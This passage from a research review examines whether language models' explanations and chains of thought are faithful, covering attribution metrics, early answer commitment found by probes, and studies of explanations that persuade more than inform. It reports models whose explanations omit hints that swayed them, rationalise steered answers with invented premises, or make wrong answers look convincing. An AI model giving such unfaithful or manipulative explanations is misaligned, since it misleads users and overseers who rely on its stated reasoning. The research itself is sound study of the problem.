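Some of the gain extended to tasks the model had not trained on. After learning to name influential words for sentiment, the larger model improved by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence task and by 4.4 on news topics. Doi and colleagues also trained models to black out the influential word or to edit the text so that the answer would change, but those skills did not transfer reliably to new tasks.

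The training and the main test both replaced words with the same placeholder, so the models were learning to predict the effect of that particular replacement. This is a useful ability, but naming "hate" as the decisive word in a complaint is much easier than explaining why a frisbee in play is in the air. The study included no commonsense questions, so it is uncertain whether the gains would extend to them. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes an alternative that requires no further training, in which a model receives the important words of an ECQA question and rewrites its explanation to include them.

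### When attribution methods disagree

All these results depend on the attribution method correctly identifying the words that mattered. If it doesn't, a low score may reflect the method's errors, and training may raise a model's score without making its explanations more faithful.

Admoni and colleagues found that their gains largely disappeared when they trained a model with one attribution method and tested it with another. On ECQA, the larger model's average correlation was 0.177 when it was trained with LIG and tested with LIME. The researchers conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. LIME and LIG ranked the same explanation highest out of five for only about 20% of the questions, the rate expected by chance.

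They argue that the training did not just exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also rose even though they trained only on rank correlation. But both measures used the same attribution scores, so errors in those scores could have affected both.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria replaced Shapley values with activation patching. They changed a few words of a question to change its answer, for instance replacing "parents" with "action" in "What kind of parents make the happiest child?" They then copied parts of the model's internal state from its run on the original question into its run on the altered one. The more a copied part restored the original output, the more it had contributed. As with CC-SHAP, the score is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the answer and to the explanation.

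The table compares the two measures for Gemma 2 models on 100 questions from CoS-E.

| Model | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| 2 billion, chat | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 9 billion | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 9 billion, chat | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 27 billion | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 27 billion, chat | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The largest chat model ranks last by CC-SHAP and second by activation patching. CC-SHAP scores also vary widely between studies. On ComVE, they ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 here, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank's highest average for explanations written after the answer was 0.12. The two teams used different models, but the gap is so large that their implementations may also have differed.

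Yeo and colleagues argue that Shapley values are less reliable than activation patching because hiding words produces fragments unlike the model's usual input. They tested this on ComVE by replacing a sentence that defies common sense with a similar one that doesn't. In the replacement sentences, the changed words received more weight than the others in only 12% of cases with Shapley values, compared with nearly 95% with activation patching. However, activation patching works by comparing the two sentences, which differ only in those words, so it is almost bound to find them important.

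Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases in which they knew which explanation was faithful. They gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful for the other. A good faithfulness metric should score the faithful explanation higher.

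Choosing at random would succeed half the time. For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP succeeded in 47% to 56% of cases in six of the eight combinations of model and task. It succeeded in 35% and 90% of cases in the other two, which both involved analogies about cities and countries, where the models had learned the false information least reliably. On questions adapted from StrategyQA, none of the seven measures that Zaman and Srivastava tested did significantly better than chance.

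## Is the answer settled before the explanation is written?

When a model explains before it answers, researchers can test causal faithfulness by altering or removing the explanation and checking whether the answer changes. On everyday questions, the answer often stays the same, and in several small models a simple detector can predict it before the explanation begins. Many of these explanations therefore seem to have little influence on the answers, though they may still correctly describe the reasons for them.

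### Cutting the explanation short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran two tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, which is now old. In the first, they cut off the model's explanation after each sentence and asked for an answer from what was left. If a model already chooses "air" after one sentence about frisbees, the remaining sentences didn't determine its choice. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the chat model continued the explanation from that point and answered.

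The scores in the table are roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where the researchers cut the explanation or inserted an error. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag consists of short texts for which the model must pick the most sensible continuation. The table includes AQuA, a set of algebra problems, for comparison.

| Task | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Score after cutting | Score after inserting an error |
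|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (easy questions) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ARC (hard questions) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

On OpenBookQA and ARC, explaining first changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. On HellaSwag, the explanations influenced more answers than on OpenBookQA, but accuracy fell by almost five points, so answers can depend on an explanation without becoming more accurate.

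Inserting errors into the explanations changed more answers than cutting text from them did. This may be because a model can fill a gap from its own knowledge, whereas an error can lead it to a different answer. However, the test can't distinguish a model that detects and ignores the error from one that never uses its explanations.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve accuracy in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the explanation with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone was not enough. Rewording the explanation also made little difference, so the original wording probably did not carry useful information beyond its plain meaning.

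Larger models relied less on their explanations. On seven of the study's eight tasks, explaining first changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Explanations also mattered less on easier addition problems. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models give less faithful reasoning on most tasks, but Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness rises with size in their word-insertion tests. Both results can be right, because a more capable model may rely less on its explanation and still describe its reasons better.

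### How confidence changes along the way

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the model's confidence by measuring the probability of its final answer after each step of the explanation. If this probability barely changes, that suggests the explanation only justifies an answer the model already favored.

They compared instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models on CommonsenseQA and several harder datasets. Reasoning models have further training that rewards them for reaching correct answers through long reasoning, and the distilled models were trained on the output of one of them, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA. Initial uncertainty is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one choice and 1 if it gives every choice the same probability.

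| Type of model | Accuracy before explaining (%) | Accuracy after explaining (%) | Average initial uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (3 models) | 74–87 | 74–86 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning (2 models) | 84–85 | 84–87 | 0.13 |
| Distilled (3 models) | 19–20 | 66–86 | 0.59 |

Across all the datasets, explaining changed the distilled models' answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models' confidence mostly stayed flat as they explained, except on difficult questions such as those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B was similar, while QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

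The distilled models seem to depend heavily on their explanations, but the CommonsenseQA figures may exaggerate this. Their initial accuracy of 19–20% matches random guessing among five choices. Yet the largest of them correctly answered 86% of the reading comprehension questions from a law school admission test without an explanation, the same share as with one. It is very unlikely that such a model lacks all everyday knowledge. More likely, it failed to give a usable answer to the CommonsenseQA questions when the prompt made it skip its usual reasoning.

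The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply at the end of the explanation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole explanation was necessary. But the last step often states the answer, so the rise may partly occur because the answer is already in the text.

### Explanations that follow a first impression

A model's initial preference can also shape the explanation it writes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines this in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers treated the probabilities of a model's direct answers as its prior belief, which they considered stronger the more those probabilities favored one choice. Four other models then judged which answer each explanation supported.

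On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B wrote shorter explanations when its prior belief was strong. These explanations focused on the favored answer, gave fewer reasons against the other choices and were more likely to support the model's first answer. They may have been shorter because easy questions need little discussion, but the model also tended to keep its first answer when it was confidently wrong, which is when reconsidering would have helped most. When its belief was weak, it changed its answers more often, sometimes correcting an error and sometimes introducing one.

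Of the three models, Mistral-7B had the strongest beliefs and was the only one whose accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell when it explained first, from 71.1% to 69.0%. OLMo2-7B was generally less certain, and its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.6%. Three models are too few to establish that strong beliefs caused the difference.

The researchers also gave each of these two models explanations written by the other. They chose cases where the explanation clearly supported one answer but the model receiving it favored another. The table shows how often the model adopted the answer the explanation supported.

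| Model that answers | Model that wrote the explanation | Strong prior belief (%) | Weak prior belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 50 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 51 | 83 |

The researchers emphasize how hard it is to correct a model's strong belief, but the figures also show that an explanation can overturn one about half the time. So an answer that a model favors from the start is not necessarily fixed.

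### Predicting the answer before the explanation

The studies so far infer a model's early preference from the answers it gives when asked directly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* looks for it inside the model. The study covers five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and four tasks with yes-or-no answers:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
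- Logical deduction: does a statement about the order of some objects follow from the description?
- Social acceptability: is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- Sports plausibility: does a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" make sense?

None of these are CommonsenseQA items, but the social and sports questions also depend on everyday or general knowledge.

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the model's internal activations at the final colon, before it wrote its explanation and answer. For 500 questions, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and subtracted the average of those that preceded a "no". The resulting direction serves as a simple detector called a linear probe. They then measured how closely the activations for 500 new questions aligned with this direction.

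They report the probe's success as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" than to one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The researchers also altered the explanations for 50 questions per model and task that the model had answered correctly. They either replaced the explanation with three dots or had GPT-5 edit it slightly so that it implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

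| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the explanation (%) | Answers changed by a misleading explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

For social questions, the probe could predict almost every answer before the explanation was written, and removing the explanation rarely changed the answer. The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where the models may work out more of the answer while they write.

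Removing the explanation changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on sports questions, where Gemma 2 9B changed its answer in 52% of cases and the smallest Qwen model in 32%.

The removal test shows whether a model needs the explanation, but not when it settled on an answer. A model given three dots can still work out the answer when it has to give one. This may be why removal changed so few answers on logical deduction, even though the probe predicted those answers less well.

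Misleading explanations had much more effect. On anachronisms, they changed more than half of the answers in every model, although the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the models form an answer early but can still abandon it.

It is also unclear whether the probe detects a decision or a property of the question that usually determines the answer. For example, most people would call "keeping things clean" appropriate because it sounds harmless, so a probe that detected harmlessness would predict the answer well. When the researchers translated the probe directions into words, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. They consider it reasonable to call such a concept the model's early answer if it is enough to determine the final one.

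### Shifting the internal answer

The researchers then tested whether the direction found by the probe influences the answer. While the model wrote its explanation and answer, they repeatedly added the "yes" direction to its activations, or subtracted it to push the model toward "no". This often reversed a correct answer. Any strong disturbance could damage the model's reasoning and make it answer at random, so they also tested equally large changes in an unrelated direction. The probe direction changed more answers, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

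Some explanations from the altered models supported the new answer with a false premise. Asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, one model normally gave a true premise and answered correctly. When the "yes" direction was added, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. Another model's explanation called "telling on people" appropriate by equating it with whistleblowing.

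Other explanations had true premises, but the answer didn't follow from them. In one question, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the model had to judge whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. Its explanation came first and repeated that limes are the cheapest, but the model then called the statement implausible, so the explanation did not lead to the answer.

GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 explanations whose answers had changed. It found that 47 had an invented premise and a conclusion that followed from it, 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. This last group became more common as the researchers increased the size of the change. The first two patterns are the easiest to interpret, but they made up less than half of the sample. When GPT-5-mini repeated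 the classification, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

These experiments show how a model can write an explanation for an answer imposed on it, but not how often, when nobody interferes, models explain answers they have already settled on. The researchers also kept changing the activations while the model gave its final answer, so they may have changed the last word directly, without affecting an earlier decision.

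### Models trained to reason

The same researchers repeated the experiments on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe predicted this model's answers much less accurately on every task except anachronisms, and adding the probe direction changed barely more answers than an unrelated change did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out most of the answer while writing, but they tested only one such model.

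Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that whether a model settles its answer before writing its explanation depends on the questions. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA. As each model reasoned, they predicted its final answer by using a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by asking another model whether the text so far revealed an answer.

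On MMLU, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before it was clear from the text. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Stopping the model once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. The study didn't include everyday questions, but most CommonsenseQA questions are probably closer to the recall questions in MMLU than to the problems in GPQA.

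Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a reasoning model's answer becomes stable. On mathematics, logic and science questions, a Gemma 4 model reached it after 13–23% of the text and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. The timing depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the questions. Both models kept writing after that point, often with phrases that suggested they were still checking or doubting the answer. The researchers excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would probably include many everyday ones.

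### An early answer that is wrong

If a model's early answer is right, the model loses little accuracy when its explanation fails to influence that answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives an example where the early answer is wrong. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away, and the model is asked whether they should walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there.

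Jo asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, this question 210 times with various instructions. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. Longer reasoning hardly helped. One typical response discussed walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but didn't address how the car would get there.

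To look for an early answer, Jo used a second language model trained to answer questions about Qwen3-8B's internal activations. This model read "walk" from the activations just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six responses that ended by recommending the car.

This suggests that the model leaned toward walking before it gave an answer, but not necessarily before it began to reason. At the very start of the response, the second model read "walk" in only 6 of the 16 cases where Qwen3-8B later recommended walking. Jo could not establish whether the preference grew stronger as the response progressed. The method was also sensitive to the form of the question. The second model usually failed when Jo asked it an open question about the coming answer, even where the answer was already in the text,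 but it did better when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive".

### Why a settled answer can have a faithful explanation

An explanation written after the answer is settled can still have explanatory faithfulness, though studies often treat it as unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning produced after the answer can be faithful and that reasoning produced before it can be unfaithful. They argue only that an explanation has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the answer depends on it.

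Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, provide evidence that such explanations can name the right factors. They point out that deleting a sentence from an explanation doesn't delete the knowledge from the model, which may still use it. For example, deleting "A frisbee in play is flying" doesn't remove the model's knowledge that frisbees fly.

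The researchers therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself. A model first explained and answered a question. They then trained it to make one sentence of the explanation less likely, adjusting only the parts of the network thought to store facts, and asked the question again without an explanation. If removing any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the explanation as faithful. They also checked that the model still answered nearly all other questions the same way.

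The researchers used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without an explanation. In a test like Lanham and colleagues', these would count as cases where the explanation made no difference. The table compares how often the answer changed when the researchers removed knowledge with how often it changed when they inserted an error into the written explanation.

| Model | OpenBookQA, knowledge removed (%) | OpenBookQA, error inserted (%) | Sports plausibility, knowledge removed (%) | Sports plausibility, error inserted (%) |
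|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3 | 18.0 | 29.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.6 | 45.9 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 35.7 | 45.3 | 36.8 |
| Phi-3 mini | 46.2 | 38.5 | 54.0 | 52.2 |

In all four models, removing knowledge from the explanation changed more OpenBookQA answers than inserting an error did. The models could answer without writing an explanation, but their answers often depended on knowledge the explanation stated.

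Tutek and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the removal may fail or the model may have a second good reason for the same answer. But the rates could also be too high. Some sentences state the answer, and training a model against such a sentence could lower the probability of the answer without affecting any reason for it. An explanation also passes if only one of its sentences matters.

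People were poor at identifying the sentences that mattered. Their ratings of how well individual sentences supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of removing the knowledge.

An explanation can also influence the answer and still be misleading. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to the questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Some distilled models wrote explanations that steadily raised their confidence in the suggested answer but never mentioned the hint. Reasoning models were often confident in the suggested answer from the start, even when their explanations acknowledged the hint.

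Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. They tested three small models on OpenBookQA, StrategyQA and ARC, and found that many explanations that omitted a hint still passed other tests of faithfulness. In one such test, replacing the explanation with dots often changed the answer. But incompleteness is a weak defense if the missing factor decided the answer.

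Models are likely to settle on answers to everyday questions early. A model that has read many descriptions of frisbees in flight may be able to choose "air" without writing anything down, just as it can answer a simple sum without working through it. Its explanation may still be accurate, but neither probing the model nor deleting its explanation can distinguish this case from one where it chose "air" because of its position in the list of options.

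Changing the question can help test whether an explanation gives the real reason for an answer. In the car wash example, the model says it recommends walking because the distance is short, and this may well be its real reason. One could test this by moving the car wash ten kilometers away. If the model then recommended driving because of the distance, its original explanation would probably be faithful, even though the reason is a bad one and the model may have settled on "walk" before writing the explanation.

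## Do explanations inform readers or only persuade them?

People usually read a model's explanation to judge whether to accept its answer or to predict how it will behave next time, and a good explanation should make them better at one of these. Researchers have found that explanations easily change people's beliefs about everyday questions, but there is much less evidence that explanations make people's judgments more accurate.

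### Arguments for either side

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether a model can persuade people for or against an answer. They took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa, with the gold answer and one random distractor for each. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote one short argument for and one against the plausibility of each of these 200 answers. They instructed the model to defend its side "no matter what" and to be as creative as it liked.

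For one question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the gold answer is "bedroom". The supporting argument was that a bedroom is a private space where the person can use a radio or phone undisturbed. The opposing argument was that many households share bedrooms, so a bedroom may not be private.

People then rated each answer's plausibility on the 1-to-5 scale from the researchers' earlier study of doubtful questions. Five people rated each answer with the supporting argument, five with the opposing argument and five with both, which made 3,000 new ratings. The ratings without an argument came from the earlier study. The table shows the averages for CommonsenseQA, with the change from the ratings without an argument in brackets.

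| Argument shown | Gold answers | Distractors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| Supporting | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) | 1.05 |
| Opposing | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) | 1.46 |

The gap between gold answers and distractors shrank in every condition, and supporting arguments cut it almost in half, though gold answers stayed ahead on average. If the arguments had helped people tell good answers from bad ones, the gap should have grown.

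Readers are sometimes right to change their minds after reading an argument, since it can remind them of a circumstance they had overlooked, and some distractors in CommonsenseQA are good answers. But people rated the same distractors 2.86 on average with a supporting argument and 1.96 with an opposing one, so their judgments depended partly on which side GPT-4o was told to take.

Palta and colleagues suggest that supporting arguments lowered the ratings of gold answers because of a principle described by the philosopher Paul Grice: speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Arguing that an obvious answer is plausible may therefore seem to imply that it is only plausible. For example, one question describes a teacher who plays an upright piano and explains the song to students, and the gold answer is "music room". GPT-4o wrote that this choice "is plausible"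 because schools commonly keep pianos there, and the average rating fell by a full point.

The wording may have contributed, since "plausible" is also the label for the middle of the rating scale. An argument that the music room was very likely might not have lowered the rating, but the researchers didn't test this. Some of the drop for gold answers could also come from the comparison with the earlier study. If the new raters were more cautious, they would have rated gold answers lower and distractors higher whatever the arguments said. This can't explain the differences between supporting and opposing arguments, because both were measured in the new ratings.

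These results weaken the case for using human approval to test validity. When raters preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E, they may have been responding partly to how well GPT-3 argued. Palta and colleagues asked people to rate answers, not explanations, so their study doesn't directly measure approval of explanations. But if a model can make a distractor more believable on request, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. Likewise, if a sensible argument can make a good answer less believable, a loss of confidence in the answer doesn't show that the explanation was bad.

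Replacing people with AI judges would not solve this problem. When seventeen language models rated the same answers, supporting arguments raised their ratings of CommonsenseQA distractors by about one point, more than twice the increase among people. Unlike people, the models also rated gold answers higher after a supporting argument. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) had also found that explanations can make wrong answers look correct to both people and AI judges.

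Ratings would be fairer if people saw explanations of both gold answers and distractors without being told which were which. High ratings would then count in an explanation's favor only if raters scored explanations of distractors clearly lower.

### Helping people answer

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether people answer more questions correctly after reading an explanation. Five people answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again, and the researchers took the majority answer each time. They called an explanation useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the final majority answer was wrong. If the majority answer was right both times, they labelled the explanation "unsure", because people might not have needed it.

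The explanations came from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5, all now old. Across the three models, 17.8% of explanations on StrategyQA were useful and 35.0% were not useful. On OpenBookQA, 15.3% were useful and 54.9% were not useful. The rates of useful explanations are low partly because, by definition, an explanation can't be useful if people already knew the answer.

An explanation can also be useful in this sense without being true. One StrategyQA question is whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, an artistic movement of the early 20th century. A model wrote in its explanation that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The explanation counted as useful because people changed their answer to "yes", which is correct. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who abandons a wrong answer gets it right, so an explanation can be useful just by making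 people doubt their first answer.

The researchers therefore also tested whether people could apply what they had read to related questions. Some of these rephrased the original question. Others kept the reasoning but reversed the answer, for example by asking whether the Moscow Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland instead of whether it would fit inside. A third kind needed similar reasoning about a different case.

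Useful explanations improved people's accuracy on the related questions, while those in the "not useful" group often lowered it. Human-written explanations helped most. The gains on questions about different cases are better evidence that readers learned something than the gains on paraphrases, because an explanation that helps with a question would likely help with a paraphrase of it too.

Since studies with people are expensive, Joshi and colleagues devised an automatic score called GEN-U. Two small T5 models answer the related questions, the first without the explanation and the second with it. Each related question scores −1 if the second model is wrong, 1 if only the second model is right, and 0 if both are right. GEN-U is the most common of these values. Its correlation with usefulness to people was only 0.227, but this was well above the 0.035 correlation for the correctness of the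 explaining model's answer to the original question.

The researchers then trained T5-Large to write explanations with higher GEN-U scores. The table shows the results on StrategyQA, with GPT-3 for comparison.

| | T5-Large before training (%) | T5-Large after training (%) | GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful explanations | 15.1 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Not useful | 44.1 | 40.2 | 25.8 |
| Unsure | 40.8 | 42.8 | 53.9 |
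| Model's own accuracy | 67.0 | 65.1 | 60.0 |

Joshi and colleagues describe this as 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones. With 458 test questions, these changes are about nine and 18 questions, so both could be due to chance. "Misleading" is also too strong a word, because the second row includes cases where people were wrong before they read the explanation. GPT-3 answered fewer questions correctly than T5-Large but wrote more helpful explanations, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its explanations will help people.

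### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation that doesn't help people answer a question may still help them understand the model. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say the same of penguins. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models meet such expectations. Their method largely avoids the problem that leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct, because an explanation of one answer seldom names the answer to a different question.

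In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked about it, GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation sounded reasonable but would mislead a reader about how the model would answer the related question.

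The researchers studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA and on a second task, choosing which of two replies to an online post people would prefer. Language models wrote related questions for each explanation. For StrategyQA, people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each related question. The main measure is precision:

precision = related questions where the model gives the implied answer / related questions with an implied answer

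On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, with little difference between explanations written before and after the answer. These figures are hard to judge because the study had no condition without explanations. Guessing would be right half the time, and a reader who knew the correct answers might often predict a capable model's answers without any explanation. Precision also excludes the roughly four in ten questions for which the explanation implied no answer.

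One check shows that the explanations did influence the predictions. When the researchers made a model generate explanations for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so readers who trusted these explanations would have understood the model less well than by tossing a coin.

Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how factually correct and coherent the explanations were (about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different raters). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict. However, each explanation's precision is calculated from only a few related questions, so the scores are noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

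Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to variations of StrategyQA questions, first with only its answer to the original question and then with its explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the increase in confidence may come from seeing the question again, but a large rise in confidence with little gain in accuracy is what one would expect if the explanations were more persuasive than informative.

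The participants also wrote their reasons. They did well when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a convincing detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would consider police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a detail that sounded relevant but didn't determine the model's next answer.

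AI judges gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two judges and 31 for the weaker. These figures may be inflated, because the judges could decline to predict, and explanations may have made them decline less often. Still, the difference suggests that an explanation that helps an AI judge may not help a person.

### A positive result and doubts about the tests

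*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the strongest evidence that explanations are informative. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should spare. In the heart disease task, for example, a model receives a patient's age, sex, symptoms and test results, predicts whether the patient has the disease, and explains its answer.

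Five other AI models then predicted the model's answer for a similar patient whose record differed in one or two features. As a baseline, they made the prediction from the first patient's record and the model's answer for the first patient, without the explanation. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote it.

Since there is less room for improvement when the baseline is high, the researchers also calculated a normalized gain:

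normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

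To test whether the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But about nine-tenths of the gain required no such knowledge, because another model's sensible account of why someone might give that answer was nearly as helpful.

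These tasks differ from commonsense questions. Each has only two possible answers and a fixed list of features, so an explanation can state a rule that can be tested on the next case, such as that older patients with chest pain are at higher risk. For a question about a frisbee, there is no obvious next case on which to test the explanation. The moral dilemmas are arguably the closest to everyday judgment, and they had the lowest normalized gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. The predictors were also AI models, so the study doesn't show how much people would have gained.

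In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues are more skeptical of faithfulness testing in general. They argue that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of their own answers. A model can respond differently to the same input each time, and a change as trivial as a missing comma can alter its answer. It may also ignore the details a researcher alters and answer from what it learned in training, or react to artificial wording. The paper contains no experiments and sets simulatability aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

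Mayne and colleagues partly answer these objections. Their altered inputs are real records rather than artificial edits, and their conclusion held when they varied the prompt. They also measured the effect of randomness by running two models repeatedly. Always predicting a model's most likely answer would have given a normalized gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, but the gain from the explanations was about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

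A more serious doubt is whether successful predictions show that an explanation is faithful. Explanations from other models helped almost as much as a model's own, so an explanation can improve predictions just by describing how most capable models would decide. But a model's own explanations did help slightly more, which is some evidence against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the processes behind their answers.

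Some researchers propose judging explanations by actionability, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions. But these researchers accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so someone still has to find out which explanations are faithful.

### Questions nobody needs answered

Actionability is especially hard to study on CommonsenseQA. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that people don't need a model to tell them what a waiter does at the end of a meal. They argue that a study of usefulness needs a task with realistic inputs that people find slow or difficult, and where they want the model's output and act on it. Only 17 of the 53 explanation datasets they examined met these conditions. Joshi and colleagues similarly left CommonsenseQA out of their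 study because people were already better at it than the models of the time.

This objection is strong against claims that explanations are useful. Explanations may fail to help people with everyday questions only because people need no help, and any benefit they do have may not carry over to medical or legal decisions. The objection is weaker against the evidence that explanations persuade, because the people in Palta and colleagues' study could draw on a lifetime of experience and the arguments still swayed them. The researchers suggest that the risk may be greater in specialized fields, but also note that factual evidence may constrain arguments more there.

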